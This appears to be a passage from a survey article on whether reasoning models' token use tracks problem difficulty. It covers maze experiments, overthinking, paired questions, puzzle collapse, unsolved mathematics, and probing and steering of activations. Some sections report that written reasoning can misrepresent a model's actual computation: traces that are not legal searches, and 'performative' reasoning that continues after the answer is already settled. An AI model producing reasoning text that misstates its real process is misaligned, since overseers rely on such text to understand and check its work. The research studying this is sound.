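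The model trained on Wilson mazes solved no Searchformer-style mazes, while the model trained on Searchformer-style mazes solved 41% of the Wilson ones. Total variation distance is the same in both directions, so loops may explain this difference better. In a loop-free maze, a search can safely add every free neighbour except the cell it came from. If the maze has loops, the search can reach the same cell from two sides and must check whether that cell is already on a list. A model trained only on Wilson mazes, which have no loops, had no need for this check in training and might keep adding the same cells. Opening a single wall in a Wilson maze could test this, because it creates a loop and leaves almost everything else unchanged.

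### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues also tested whether a trace has to relate to its maze. They shuffled the traces in the training data, so each maze kept its correct path but got another maze's search trace. Trace length was therefore unrelated to the maze's difficulty. The resulting model still solved 83.3% of new Wilson mazes, compared with 79.9% after training on correct traces and 10.0% after training on paths alone. On Searchformer-style mazes, shuffling raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%.

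This is strong evidence that small models can benefit from intermediate tokens that don't describe a solution. The result only partly carried over to Qwen3-8B, a larger model pretrained on general text. The content of the traces did matter on depth-first mazes, where Qwen3-8B solved 99.3% after training on correct traces and 76.6% after training on shuffled ones. The shuffled traces brought no benefit over training on paths alone, after which it solved 78.2%.

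Valmeekam and colleagues then trained their small models further with GRPO, the reward method used to train DeepSeek-R1, on new mazes of the kind each had already been trained on. The model trained on correct Wilson traces improved from 79.9% to 89.6% on Wilson mazes but still solved none of the mazes with loops. The model trained on Searchformer-style mazes improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on mazes of that kind, while the share of its correct paths with legal traces fell from 81% to 43%. If a trace isn't a legal search, its length doesn't measure the number of search steps. The researchers don't report trace lengths after this training, so it is unclear whether the training changed how length relates to difficulty.

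These experiments are central to a wider critique by Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*. They object to readers inferring a sudden insight from "aha" in a model's output, as they would with a person. They argue that the model's next step differs from the previous one only because its context now contains one more token. They consider token counts an equally poor measure of "thinking effort", and critics of the comparison with human thinking times have made a similar objection. They also describe an experiment in which seeing a model's intermediate tokens made people more likely to accept its wrong answers.

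Their claim is narrower than the paper's title. They accept that intermediate tokens improve answers and that some may have a readable meaning, but deny that users can rely on that meaning. The tokens may instead work as extra prompt text that makes a correct answer more likely. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati compared this to mumbling words to jog one's memory.

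*State over Tokens* (2025) offers another account, in which the tokens written so far carry the state of the computation from one pass through the network to the next. They can do this even if their meaning as English is misleading. On this view, the token count could measure how many steps a computation took, whether or not the tokens can be read as thoughts.

### Other models trained under controlled conditions

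Zhao and colleagues found behaviour closer to a true input–length mapping. They trained small models on strings of letters, with tasks such as moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. Models trained only on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters. In the paper's examples, the models added or dropped tokens, reproducing the reasoning length from training. Llama and Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion weights lost accuracy in a similar way after training on these tasks. But training on only one length doesn't teach a model that length should vary. The maze model was trained on many lengths, which may be why it coped with mazes easier than any in its training.

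Training by reward can produce a procedure that extends further beyond the training data. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task with two separate chains of points. The model receives all the links in scrambled order and a starting point, and must name the end of that point's chain. It earns a reward only for the right final answer, so it could earn the full reward by following the chain straight to the end or by first going back and forth along it for thousands of steps.

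A one-layer transformer provably learns to walk straight to the end of the maze if enough training examples start near it. It also does so from starting points further away than any in training. The length of its reasoning then equals the number of links left to cross, so it matches the difficulty exactly even though the reward doesn't penalize length. Without these easy examples, the model learns almost nothing in any practical amount of training. The proof assumes a simplified transformer that already slightly prefers to step forwards.

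An experiment with a Qwen model of 3 billion weights is consistent with the theory. The model had to solve systems of arithmetic equations, and apart from a required format, only a reward for correct answers guided its reasoning. After training on problems of complexity 1 to 10, it solved 91.6% of problems of complexity 15, compared with 52.9% after training only on problems of complexity 15. In a version of the task with a single chain of dependencies, the model first traced the chain back and then calculated forwards in 98 of 100 correct solutions. Reasoning length can therefore increase with difficulty beyond the training data when the model has learned a procedure that works there. The model still doesn't need to estimate its chance of success, because the procedure ends when no steps remain.

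*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) reports that tests on familiar problems can also miss improvement. In small models trained only on final answers, allowing more computation during training kept improving accuracy on unfamiliar problems after accuracy on familiar ones had levelled off.

### Large reasoning models

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites the maze result as evidence that trace length often reflects closeness to training data. The result shows that length can match difficulty on familiar problems without any monitoring, so a match on standard mathematics tests is weak evidence that a large model regulates its effort. It can't show that large models lose the match on unfamiliar problems, since they have trained on far more varied material and often with rewards. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed likewise acknowledged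 that failures in small open models may not carry over to the newest models.

Token counts compare poorly across large models. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) gave several models pictures of the same 110 mazes. GPT-5.5 at low effort used 1,096 tokens per solved maze, while Gemini 3 Flash used 15,171. A raw count therefore reflects a model's method and training as well as the problem.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, tested a different sense of "performative" reasoning in *Reasoning Theater*. Reasoning is performative in this sense when a model keeps writing as if undecided after its activations already indicate the answer. In R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a probe could read the final answer well before it was clear from the text, especially on easy factual questions. On difficult science questions, the text looked more like genuine reasoning. Some of the length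 on easy questions therefore seems to add little to the answer, which doesn't fit a model that stops as soon as it is confident. But the results on hard questions mean that large models' reasoning isn't always performative.

Models also respond to difficulty in ways that reasoning length doesn't capture. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) measured how direct a path a model's activations took as the model wrote. On competitive programming problems, after correcting for length, directness had a median correlation of 0.41 with difficulty in six reasoning models, and about −0.04 in comparable models without reasoning training. This is a correlation across finished texts, so it doesn't show that the models use any estimate of difficulty to control their reasoning.

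## Easy sums, compound questions and hard puzzles: where models spend too much or too little

The small maze model's reasoning length stopped tracking difficulty on unfamiliar mazes. In large reasoning models, this can happen on ordinary material too. They may reason at length about a trivial sum, reason less about two joined questions than about the same questions asked separately, and shorten their reasoning just as a puzzle becomes too hard for them.

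### Long reasoning on trivial questions

In late 2024, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, asked several models what 2 plus 3 is. Models in the style of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, used far more tokens than conventional language models did. Chen and colleagues called this overthinking, meaning a lot of computation on simple problems for minimal benefit. They then trained one such model, QwQ-32B-Preview, on its own outputs to make its reasoning more efficient. This reduced overthinking on MATH500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, without reducing accuracy. At least some of the original length was therefore learned in training and unnecessary for reaching the answers.

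Long reasoning about an easy question isn't wasteful if it catches mistakes, so *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) defines overthinking as thought tokens that bring little or no gain in performance. This definition resembles the value of computation, but researchers can apply it only after seeing the answer.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) recorded where in its reasoning Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a right answer. On small puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones, much as R1 kept reconsidering answers it had already reached. But the method exaggerates this pattern because the researchers counted each distinct solution only once. If the model went through the right moves again as a check, the repeat wasn't counted, although each new wrong solution was. The comparison with non-reasoning models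 is better evidence of waste, because those models did as well or better on the small puzzles with fewer tokens.

Some researchers think that extra reasoning can also do harm. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on HiToM, a set of stories about what one character believes another believes. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.838 at its lowest effort setting and 0.693 at its highest. However, the researchers limited outputs to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, which is roughly 8,000 to 9,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so the limit may have cut many of them off. On two other tests of the same kind, the effort setting made hardly any difference to accuracy.

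More recent models use more tokens on harder problems, but at higher effort settings, models released in 2025 and 2026 can still do a good deal of reasoning that doesn't improve their results. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) tested 22 models on 820 new problems that require several kinds of reasoning at once, with many of the models run at more than one effort setting. The average number of tokens per problem rose steadily with difficulty, though this doesn't show that the models used few enough on the easiest problems. Raising GPT-5.4 Pro from high to extra-high effort improved its score by 0.012, well within the margin of error, on a scale where the models span about 3 points. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b likewise gained nothing from high effort on the easiest third of its questions.

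### Two questions in one prompt

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, gave DeepSeek-R1 a question about squaring and a longer one that asked it to sum first and then square. R1 averaged 1,197 tokens and 38% accuracy on the squaring question, and 817 tokens and 50% accuracy on the longer one. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* took its headline from this example, but mistakenly gave the lower accuracy to the longer question. The example is weak evidence. The main experiments used eight attempts per question, and if this example did too, R1 got the squaring question right three times and the longer one four times.

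The rest of the study mostly contradicts its headline finding. Zhang and colleagues wrote 40 questions in mathematics, science, language and code, each with 30 variants that repeat the same kind of operation an increasing number of times. For ten of the eleven models, the rank correlation between a variant's position in the series and the average reasoning length was 0.967 or higher. The smallest model, a version of R1 with 1.5 billion weights, had a correlation of 0.875. Its correlation on language questions alone was −0.35, and it wrote no reasoning at all on some code questions. These correlations show that reasoning length generally rises with difficulty, but the variants with more operations also have longer solutions.

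Their other test is more informative. They paired 500 questions from MATH500 so that the two in each pair came from different subjects, and asked each model the questions separately and then together. The test doesn't depend on knowing how much reasoning a question needs, which nobody can say. If a model writes 2,000 tokens on one question and 3,000 on an unrelated one, it should write about 5,000 on the pair. A model would come close to that total if it worked on each part until it was confident, or if it wrote out two solutions in full. But a model that has learned a typical length for mathematics prompts might write only as much for the pair as for a single question.

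The score for each model is its average gap as a share of the expected total:

$$\mathrm{nMAD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big|\,C(x_{12}) - C(x_1) - C(x_2)\,\big|}{\mathbb{E}\,\big[\,C(x_1) + C(x_2)\,\big]}$$

Here *C* is the average reasoning length, *x₁* and *x₂* are the separate questions, and *x₁₂* is the pair. If the model wrote 3,500 tokens on the pair in the example, the gap would be 1,500 and the score 0.30. The eleven models scored between 0.32 and 0.53, and they wrote fewer tokens on most pairs than on the two separate questions combined. Two models trained to control their reasoning length scored 0.33 and 0.34, no better than the best of the others. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.34, but that figure is less reliable because Google's service returns only a summary of the reasoning. Putting the separate questions into the same format as the pairs barely changed the scores of the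 models checked.

Chance accounts for part of the gap. If the lengths of attempts at the same question typically vary by half their average, even a perfectly additive model would score about 0.17 when lengths are averaged over eight attempts. But chance wouldn't make most of the pairs deviate in the same direction.

For most of the models, the scores also rule out the simplest learned mapping, which gives every prompt the same length. A model that did this would spend half the expected total on a pair of questions. A score of 0.34 means that the pairs got at least 66% of the expected total on average, and ten of the models spent at least 58%. They wrote more for two questions than for one, but not enough to match the expected total.

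A model can have good reasons to use fewer tokens on a pair of questions than on the two separately. Some work, such as settling on a format, needs doing only once. Questions from different subjects may also overlap. One published pair joins a question about the diagonal of a field to an equation with a square root, and both involve squares and roots. If much of the reasoning on a single easy question is needless checking, a model that drops some of it on a pair has improved. The benefit of checking may also change. Suppose another check would raise the chance of getting one answer right from 90% to 94%. If that question is graded alone, the check adds 0.04 points to the expected score. If the grader gives a point only when both answers are right, and the other answer has a 50% chance of being right, the same check adds 0.02. A careful reasoner might then skip it. Another possible explanation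 for the lower token use is that the limit of 20,480 tokens was the same for one question as for two and so cut off more of the pairs.

Accuracy helps to show whether shorter reasoning is efficient or leaves out necessary work. The small version of R1 averaged 2,177 tokens on a question about choosing cookies and 3,547 on one about dividing polynomials, and it answered both correctly every time. Given the two questions together, it averaged 732 tokens and was right a quarter of the time, which suggests that it reasoned too little. In one failed attempt, it added up eleven numbers, got −1 instead of −10, and moved on without checking.

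Zhang and colleagues then trained four of the models to be more additive. A larger model wrote eight answers to each question and each pair, and they kept the combination of correct answers in which the length of the pair's answer was closest to the combined length of the two single answers. Training on about 3,900 such examples lowered the small R1's score from 0.53 to 0.31. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose by 3 to 5 percentage points across the models, which was 1 to 3 points more than the gain from training on randomly chosen correct answers. This selection also favours longer answers to pairs and shorter answers to single questions, so the gain may come from those lengths rather than from additivity itself. The small number of examples needed to change the lengths suggests that a model learns much of how long to make its answers from the texts it imitates.

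Zhang and colleagues propose a broader law, that an ideal model's reasoning length is proportional to the length of the shortest correct solution. Additivity suggests this law, because if ten unrelated questions of equal complexity take ten times as much reasoning as one, then a single question ten times as complex should also take ten times as much. But the law doesn't consider whether the work is worth doing. Judged by the value of computation, a reasoner with no hope of finishing a long solution should stop early, which would violate the law.

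### Puzzles past a model's reach

The best-known case of models spending less effort on harder problems comes from puzzle experiments by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple. In the Tower of Hanoi, the model must move a stack of discs to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 255 for eight. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers change places along a line. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own is present. In Blocks World, the model must rearrange stacks of blocks into a new order. The model had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list.

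Shojaee and colleagues tested o3-mini at two effort settings, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, and beyond some size each model solved almost none. Reasoning length rose with puzzle size at first, then began to fall near the point where accuracy collapsed, although most attempts were far below the token limit (64,000 for Claude and the DeepSeek models). This drop was largest in o3-mini and smallest in Claude. The researchers interpret it as a sign of a fundamental limit on how these models scale their reasoning.

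Critics objected that long solutions don't fit into the output. Shojaee and colleagues responded in a revised version of the paper, which leaves out towers of more than 12 discs. The objection still has some force at 12 discs, where the list of moves would take about 41,000 tokens, at roughly ten tokens per move. The instructions asked for the complete list in both the reasoning and the answer, and it wouldn't fit twice. But the models began to fail at seven or eight discs, where the list takes at most about 2,600 tokens. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

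Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't all cross in a boat for three, so giving up early on those puzzles is the right response. The revised version leaves them out. But most of the models' failures on this puzzle start at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

Another objection is that small errors add up. A model that gets 99% of its moves right will complete the 31 moves of a five-disc tower 73% of the time and the 255 moves of an eight-disc tower only 8% of the time, with no sudden loss of ability. Shojaee and colleagues reply that R1 also collapsed when they switched off random sampling. This is a weak reply, since a model can make mistakes without any randomness. Their accuracy figures are better evidence against the objection. Claude solved the five-disc tower nearly every time. Even if its success rate there were only 95%, the same error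 rate per move would give about 66% at eight discs, but its actual rate was close to zero.

The objections therefore don't overturn the finding that accuracy collapses, at least for these models from early 2025. The finding that reasoning gets shorter is less certain for the largest towers, where a model might have cut its reasoning short because the full list of moves was too long to write. Models given a step-by-step algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. They seem to have had trouble carrying out a long procedure without a mistake, and it isn't obvious that more reasoning of the same kind would have helped.

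A puzzle's familiarity may matter more than its size. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong by the fourth or fifth move in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, and they warn against using the number of moves to compare difficulty between different puzzles.

### Unsolved mathematics

Newer models can solve much harder problems than these puzzles. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) collected 113 mathematical problems, 103 of which had no known solution. GPT-5.6 Sol Max solved six of the 103. The researchers sorted the problems into four levels, from problems already solved (level 0) to problems whose solution would be a major breakthrough (level 3). The table shows the average number of tokens, in thousands,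 that five models used on the problems they failed to solve.

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Change from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.1 | 63.5 | 61.8 | 54.8 | −31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 101.7 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 73.9 | −27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.3 | 24.3 | 22.1 | 19.9 | −36% |
| GLM 5.1 | 65.6 | 67.9 | 59.5 | 59.4 | −9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60.9 | 53.7 | 60.6 | 64.1 | +5% |

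Shrinking effort is thus not confined to the models of early 2025, but it isn't universal. The decline is also smaller than it looks. Level 0 has only ten problems, and each model tried each problem once. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each solved three, so their level 0 figures are based on only the seven they failed. From level 1 to level 3, their effort fell by 10% to 18%. The researchers used their own judgement to set the levels, which they call a guide rather than a precise measure.

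Wang and colleagues also used keywords in the reasoning to count how often three of the models changed their approach. The rate rose with difficulty in all three, from 1.16 to 1.81 changes per thousand tokens in DeepSeek and from 1.45 to 3.41 in Kimi. The researchers suggest that models abandon lines of reasoning sooner on hard problems and so use fewer tokens overall. This fits DeepSeek's results, but Kimi wrote slightly more at level 3 than at level 0 despite changing approach more than twice as often, so frequent changes don't necessarily lead a model to stop early.

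On the GIM problems, the average number of tokens rose roughly exponentially with difficulty, with no downturn. Patel and colleagues report that essentially every model reasoned longer on harder problems. They estimated difficulty from the models' own scores, so it reflects how hard a problem is for models rather than for people. The curve averages over all the models and counts prompt tokens as well as answer tokens, so it could hide a single model's decline on the hardest problems.

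The three sets of results may be compatible. Even the strongest model would be expected to score less than half on many GIM problems, but most of them give partial credit, so further work could still raise the score. On the large puzzles, one wrong move ruined the whole answer, and the models' chance of success was close to zero. Rising effort on the GIM problems and falling effort on the large puzzles would both be consistent with the value of computation.

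### Sensible withdrawal or failure of control

People also give up when their confidence falls below a minimum, as Ackerman proposed, though the labour-in-vain effect shows that they often persist without benefit. If models gave up on hopeless problems in this way, we would expect their token use to drop much more than it did in unsolved mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro spent an average of nearly 55,000 tokens on each level 3 problem and solved none of them. It gave up a little sooner on the hardest problems, but still far too late, judged by the value of computation.

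Training could also produce the fall without any judgement during the attempt. When tokens are penalised, GRPO favours the shortest answer if every attempt at a problem fails, just as it does if every attempt succeeds. DeepSeek trained its V4 models with length penalties, so this may account for part of their decline. The resulting policy would be sensible, since it saves tokens that wouldn't improve the result, but it could still be a learned mapping from input to length.

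An experimenter can test fairly easily whether stopping early lowers accuracy, by blocking the token that ends the reasoning, as the software for s1 did, and making the model continue on puzzles where its reasoning had become shorter. If accuracy stays at zero, stopping was harmless. If it rises, the model stopped on problems it could have solved, which would be a failure of control.

Even when stopping early does no harm because the model can't solve the puzzle anyway, the model may have only learned to stop when it sees a certain number of discs. An experimenter could test this with a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi that is only 20 moves from completion. It has as many discs as a puzzle the model can't solve, but its remaining solution is shorter than that of a five-disc tower. A model that responds to the number of discs should cut its reasoning short here too, and may fail as a result. One that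 estimates its chance of success should work through the 20 moves. The experimenter could also test the reverse case with an unsolvable River Crossing puzzle that is worded like a familiar, solvable one. A model that monitors its progress should eventually stop and report that it is stuck.

Wang and colleagues report that in one failed attempt at a problem about the volume of a knot, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote "I'm going to fail. But I must output something" and submitted a guess. They also found it writing as if short of time, although its instructions mentioned no time limit. The model seems to have judged that it was unlikely to succeed and given up. But people also write such sentences when they give up on hard problems, and the model may have learned the words along with the habit of stopping. Such remarks would be better evidence if they predicted which attempts had no prospect of success,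 and if the model kept working when an experimenter gave it a useful hint at that point.

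## Difficulty signals inside the model before it starts to reason

A model's written remarks about its chances of success may be only a habit of wording, so researchers also look for an estimate of difficulty in its activations. They can look before the model writes any reasoning, because the activations at the end of the question already contain what the model has extracted from the text. If a model estimates its chance of success in advance and uses that estimate to decide how long to reason, those activations should contain the estimate, and changing it should change the length of the reasoning.

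### Probing and steering

A linear probe tests the first of these predictions. It multiplies each number in the activations by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here *h* is the list of activations for one question, *w* holds one weight per activation, *b* is a constant, and *ŷ* is the predicted value, such as the reasoning length. Researchers fit *w* and *b* on some questions and test the predictions on others, without changing the model.

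An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information related to the predicted quantity, but not that the model uses that information. Suppose a model writes long reasoning on geometry questions because its training examples included long reasoning for them. A probe that recognises geometry would then predict length well, even if the model never estimates how hard a question is.

Steering can show causes because it changes the activations directly:

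$$h' = h + \lambda r$$

*r* is the chosen direction and λ is the strength. If the reasoning gets longer or shorter, something along *r* affects its length. The experiment doesn't show what *r* represents, because one direction can combine several properties of a question.

### A direction that changes reasoning length

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used both methods in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*. They studied QwQ-32B and several smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, using questions from MATH, a set of competition problems in five difficulty levels. Probes on a model's activations for a question predicted how long the model would reason, with correlations above 0.8 on held-out questions. The later layers gave the best predictions.

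They then looked for a direction from easy to hard questions. For each level *i* from 2 to 5, they took the average activations and subtracted the average for level 1:

$$r_i = \bar{h}_i - \bar{h}_1$$

The four directions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means two directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. Some of the similarity comes from subtracting the same level 1 average each time, but that alone would give only 0.5 if the five averages were equally far apart in unrelated directions. The difference from level 1 also grew with the level, roughly in proportion to the extra tokens the models wrote.

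To steer the model, Sheng and colleagues averaged the four directions and added the result at strengths from −0.2 to 0.2. The table shows the effect on a version of R1 with 7 billion weights, for difficult science questions and questions about what a short program does.

| Strength | Science: tokens | Science: accuracy | Programs: tokens | Programs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1,022 | 5.7% | 281 | 61.9% |
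| −0.1 | 5,251 | 22.3% | 678 | 72.7% |
| 0 | 6,998 | 33.9% | 1,626 | 79.2% |
| 0.1 | 7,876 | 40.2% | 2,943 | 74.6% |
| 0.2 | 8,380 | 40.3% | 4,688 | 80.9% |

Moderate positive steering raised this model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems from 50.4% to 55.0%. That is 11 more correct answers in 240 attempts, so chance could account for much of the gain. On two larger sets of mathematics problems, accuracy rose by 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points.

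The strongest negative steering shortened the reasoning, but the model's 5.7% score on the science questions suggests that it also often failed to give a usable answer. Those questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%. The direction also didn't work the same way in every model. In the 14-billion-weight version, positive steering shortened the reasoning on the science questions from 6,366 tokens to 5,137.

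On easy questions, milder negative steering removed many tokens without reducing accuracy. Without steering, the 32-billion-parameter version of R1 wrote 2,253 tokens to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on up to − 100, reaching −50 by several methods. With steering, it grouped the numbers into 50 pairs worth −1 each and stopped.

Steering changes the length of the reasoning at least partly through the token that ends it. Before choosing each token, a model scores every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. Negative steering raised the closing token's score and positive steering lowered it, and both affected this score much more than those of randomly chosen tokens.

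Sheng and colleagues argue that the closing token's score is a result of planning rather than its cause. As evidence, they report that multiplying the score by a constant, without steering, didn't reproduce the effect of steering. With a factor of 0.8, the 7-billion-weight model's reasoning grew from 3,393 tokens to 11,309, and it solved no problems. But multiplying changes high scores more than low ones. A factor of 0.8 takes 4 points off a score of 20 and only 0.4 off a score of 2, so it interferes most where the model was about to stop. A fairer test would add the same shift that steering produces. They also report that positive steering raised the scores of words such as "Wait", but the rise for "Wait" was less than a millionth.

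### Planning or textual cues

The steering results show that the direction affects when reasoning stops. They are weaker evidence that the model plans a length in advance, because Sheng and colleagues added the direction at every position, including during the reasoning. To test for a plan, an experimenter could steer only the question's activations.

The direction also may not represent an estimate of difficulty. Questions at level 5 may differ from those at level 1 in topic, vocabulary and notation, and subtracting the averages captures all of these differences. The model could have learned in training to associate such features with long reasoning. This learned input–length mapping could also produce accurate probes, nearly identical directions and an effect of steering.

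*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) supports this alternative. In tests of probes on 12 kinds of task, activations early in the reasoning mostly predicted its total length poorly. The exceptions were two tasks on lists of numbers, where the length of the reasoning is proportional to the length of the list, so a probe could do well just by detecting how long the list was. The prediction failed on a third task, where the model had to say whether a path connected two points and the input offered no such shortcut. Sheng's high correlations all come from mathematics, where vocabulary might provide a similar shortcut.

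The activations also did not contain an early plan of the answer on such tasks. When the model had to say whether a digit occurred an even or odd number of times, the accuracy of a probe for the final answer stayed near 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then exceeded 90%.

*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* describes another steering experiment, which used a direction for difficulty itself. The researchers estimated the difficulty of programming problems from the success of 32 models, then trained a probe to predict it after removing whatever reasoning length could account for. They added or subtracted the probe's direction, by up to three standard deviations, while the 7-billion-parameter version of R1 was reasoning. The model's average reasoning length changed by no more than about 5%, as it did with a random direction and with one at right angles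 to the probe's.

This is evidence that the model doesn't use the difficulty estimate that the probe reads to regulate its reasoning length. Steering along Sheng's direction did strongly change the same model's length. But removing length from the probe may have removed the part that controls stopping, and the researchers steered only one layer. Their difficulty scores also pool results from many models, so they may not match this model's own chance of success. The reported average lengths, 38,000 to 41,000 tokens, are above the limit of 32,768 in the main experiments, so it is hard to know how freely the length could vary.

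A test by Sheng and colleagues also fits the textual explanation. They altered 100 everyday questions with an attack that makes models reason for needlessly long without reducing their accuracy. The probe predicted much longer reasoning for the altered questions, so it picks up features of a text that lengthen reasoning even when the underlying question is no harder. A further test could rewrite an easy problem in the vocabulary of a hard one and measure whether the activations move along Sheng's direction.

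### Human difficulty and the model's own difficulty

MATH's levels can't show whose difficulty a model registers. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, separated the two using problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. For human difficulty, they used scores from item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of problems and the ability of students together. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

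$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

where θ is the student's ability and *b* is the problem's difficulty. A student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one whose ability is a unit higher has a 73% chance. For model difficulty, they measured how often each model solved the same problems, over 5 attempts for gpt-oss-20b and 50 for smaller Qwen models.

They trained the probes on the models' activations for each question and tested them on 2,975 further problems. They also tested a predictor based only on the question's words, with rare words given more weight. The table shows rank correlations between predicted and actual values for two of the models, one of them at three effort settings.

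| Prediction | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | gpt-oss-20b, low | gpt-oss-20b, medium | gpt-oss-20b, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, from activations | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, from words | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's success rate, from activations | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success rate, from words | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Vocabulary alone thus predicts human difficulty quite well, while question length has a correlation of only 0.15. Most of what a probe reads about human difficulty could come from the words, and the same may be true of Sheng's direction. Activations have a larger advantage over words in predicting the model's own success, with correlations 0.15 to 0.19 higher. This is better evidence that a model has some estimate of its chance of success before it starts to reason, though a probe might also be using the structure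 of the question, which a list of words leaves out.

For gpt-oss-20b, the correlation with success falls from 0.58 to 0.40 as the effort setting rises. Lugoloobi and colleagues infer that more reasoning makes the signal less accessible, but part of the fall may come from the measurement. The model's accuracy on these problems, by majority vote over five attempts, rises from 60% to 84%, so at high effort many problems probably have the same perfect score. If the model solved 70% of the problems in all five attempts, even a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of only about 0.81, because those problems would all be tied.

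A measure called AUROC avoids most of this difficulty with ties. It is the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three solved problems have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two failed ones have 0.6 and 0.2. The solved problem scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

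The probe's average AUROC for gpt-oss-20b across three mathematics tests fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. Most of this fall comes from AIME 2025, which has 30 problems. The model failed only two of them at high effort. On MATH, with 5,000 test problems, the AUROC stayed at about 0.85. On the American Mathematics Competitions problems, it fell from 0.79 to 0.69, which is firmer evidence of a decline because that test set is large. One possible reason is that success at high effort depends more on what happens during the reasoning, such as whether the model detects a mistake. An estimate made in advance would then be less useful, and good regulation would require monitoring during the reasoning.

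A program can use the signal even if the model doesn't. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to send each question to one of five combinations of model and effort setting. On MATH, this was about as accurate as gpt-oss-20b at high effort (92%) and cost about 70% less. But using the medium setting for every question gave 91.4% at a similar saving, so the probes added little on this benchmark.

### Which difficulty does reasoning length follow?

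Lugoloobi and colleagues also compared these measures with the number of tokens gpt-oss-20b wrote. They conclude that the model's reasoning length follows how hard people find a problem, even when the model can solve it easily, rather than the model's own uncertainty. If so, the model would be following something like a mapping learned from human solutions, instead of adjusting its effort to its own chance of solving the problem.

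Their plots don't establish this. Length rises with human difficulty at every effort setting, but it also falls as the model's actual success and the success predicted by the probe rise. A model that worked longer on problems it was more likely to fail would produce the same slopes. Human and model difficulty are correlated in this collection, so length could depend on only one of them and still correlate with both.

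A partial correlation could help separate them. It measures how two quantities are related once a third is held fixed. For reasoning length *L*, the model's failure rate *M* and human difficulty *H*, it is

$$\rho_{LM \cdot H} = \frac{\rho_{LM} - \rho_{LH}\,\rho_{MH}}{\sqrt{(1 - \rho_{LH}^2)(1 - \rho_{MH}^2)}}$$

Suppose human difficulty has a correlation of 0.6 with length and 0.5 with the model's failure rate. If length and failure rate have a correlation of 0.3, their partial correlation, controlling for human difficulty, is zero. Length would then have no separate relationship with the model's own difficulty, as the researchers conclude. If the correlation is 0.5, the partial correlation is about 0.29, so length is also related to the model's own difficulty. Length falls as success rises in both cases, so the plots would slope the same way.

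*Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) applies this method to image recognition. Across 10,000 pictures, the time a network used correlated with people's reaction times at 0.299. The correlation was still 0.258 after controlling for the pictures' difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about the label, so shared difficulty explained only a small part of it.

For gpt-oss-20b, five attempts per problem may be too few for such a calculation. A problem the model solves 87% of the time has an even chance of being solved five times out of five, so a perfect score doesn't mean the problem is easy for it. This noise weakens the measured relationship between length and difficulty for the model, and some of that relationship would then appear as an effect of difficulty for humans.

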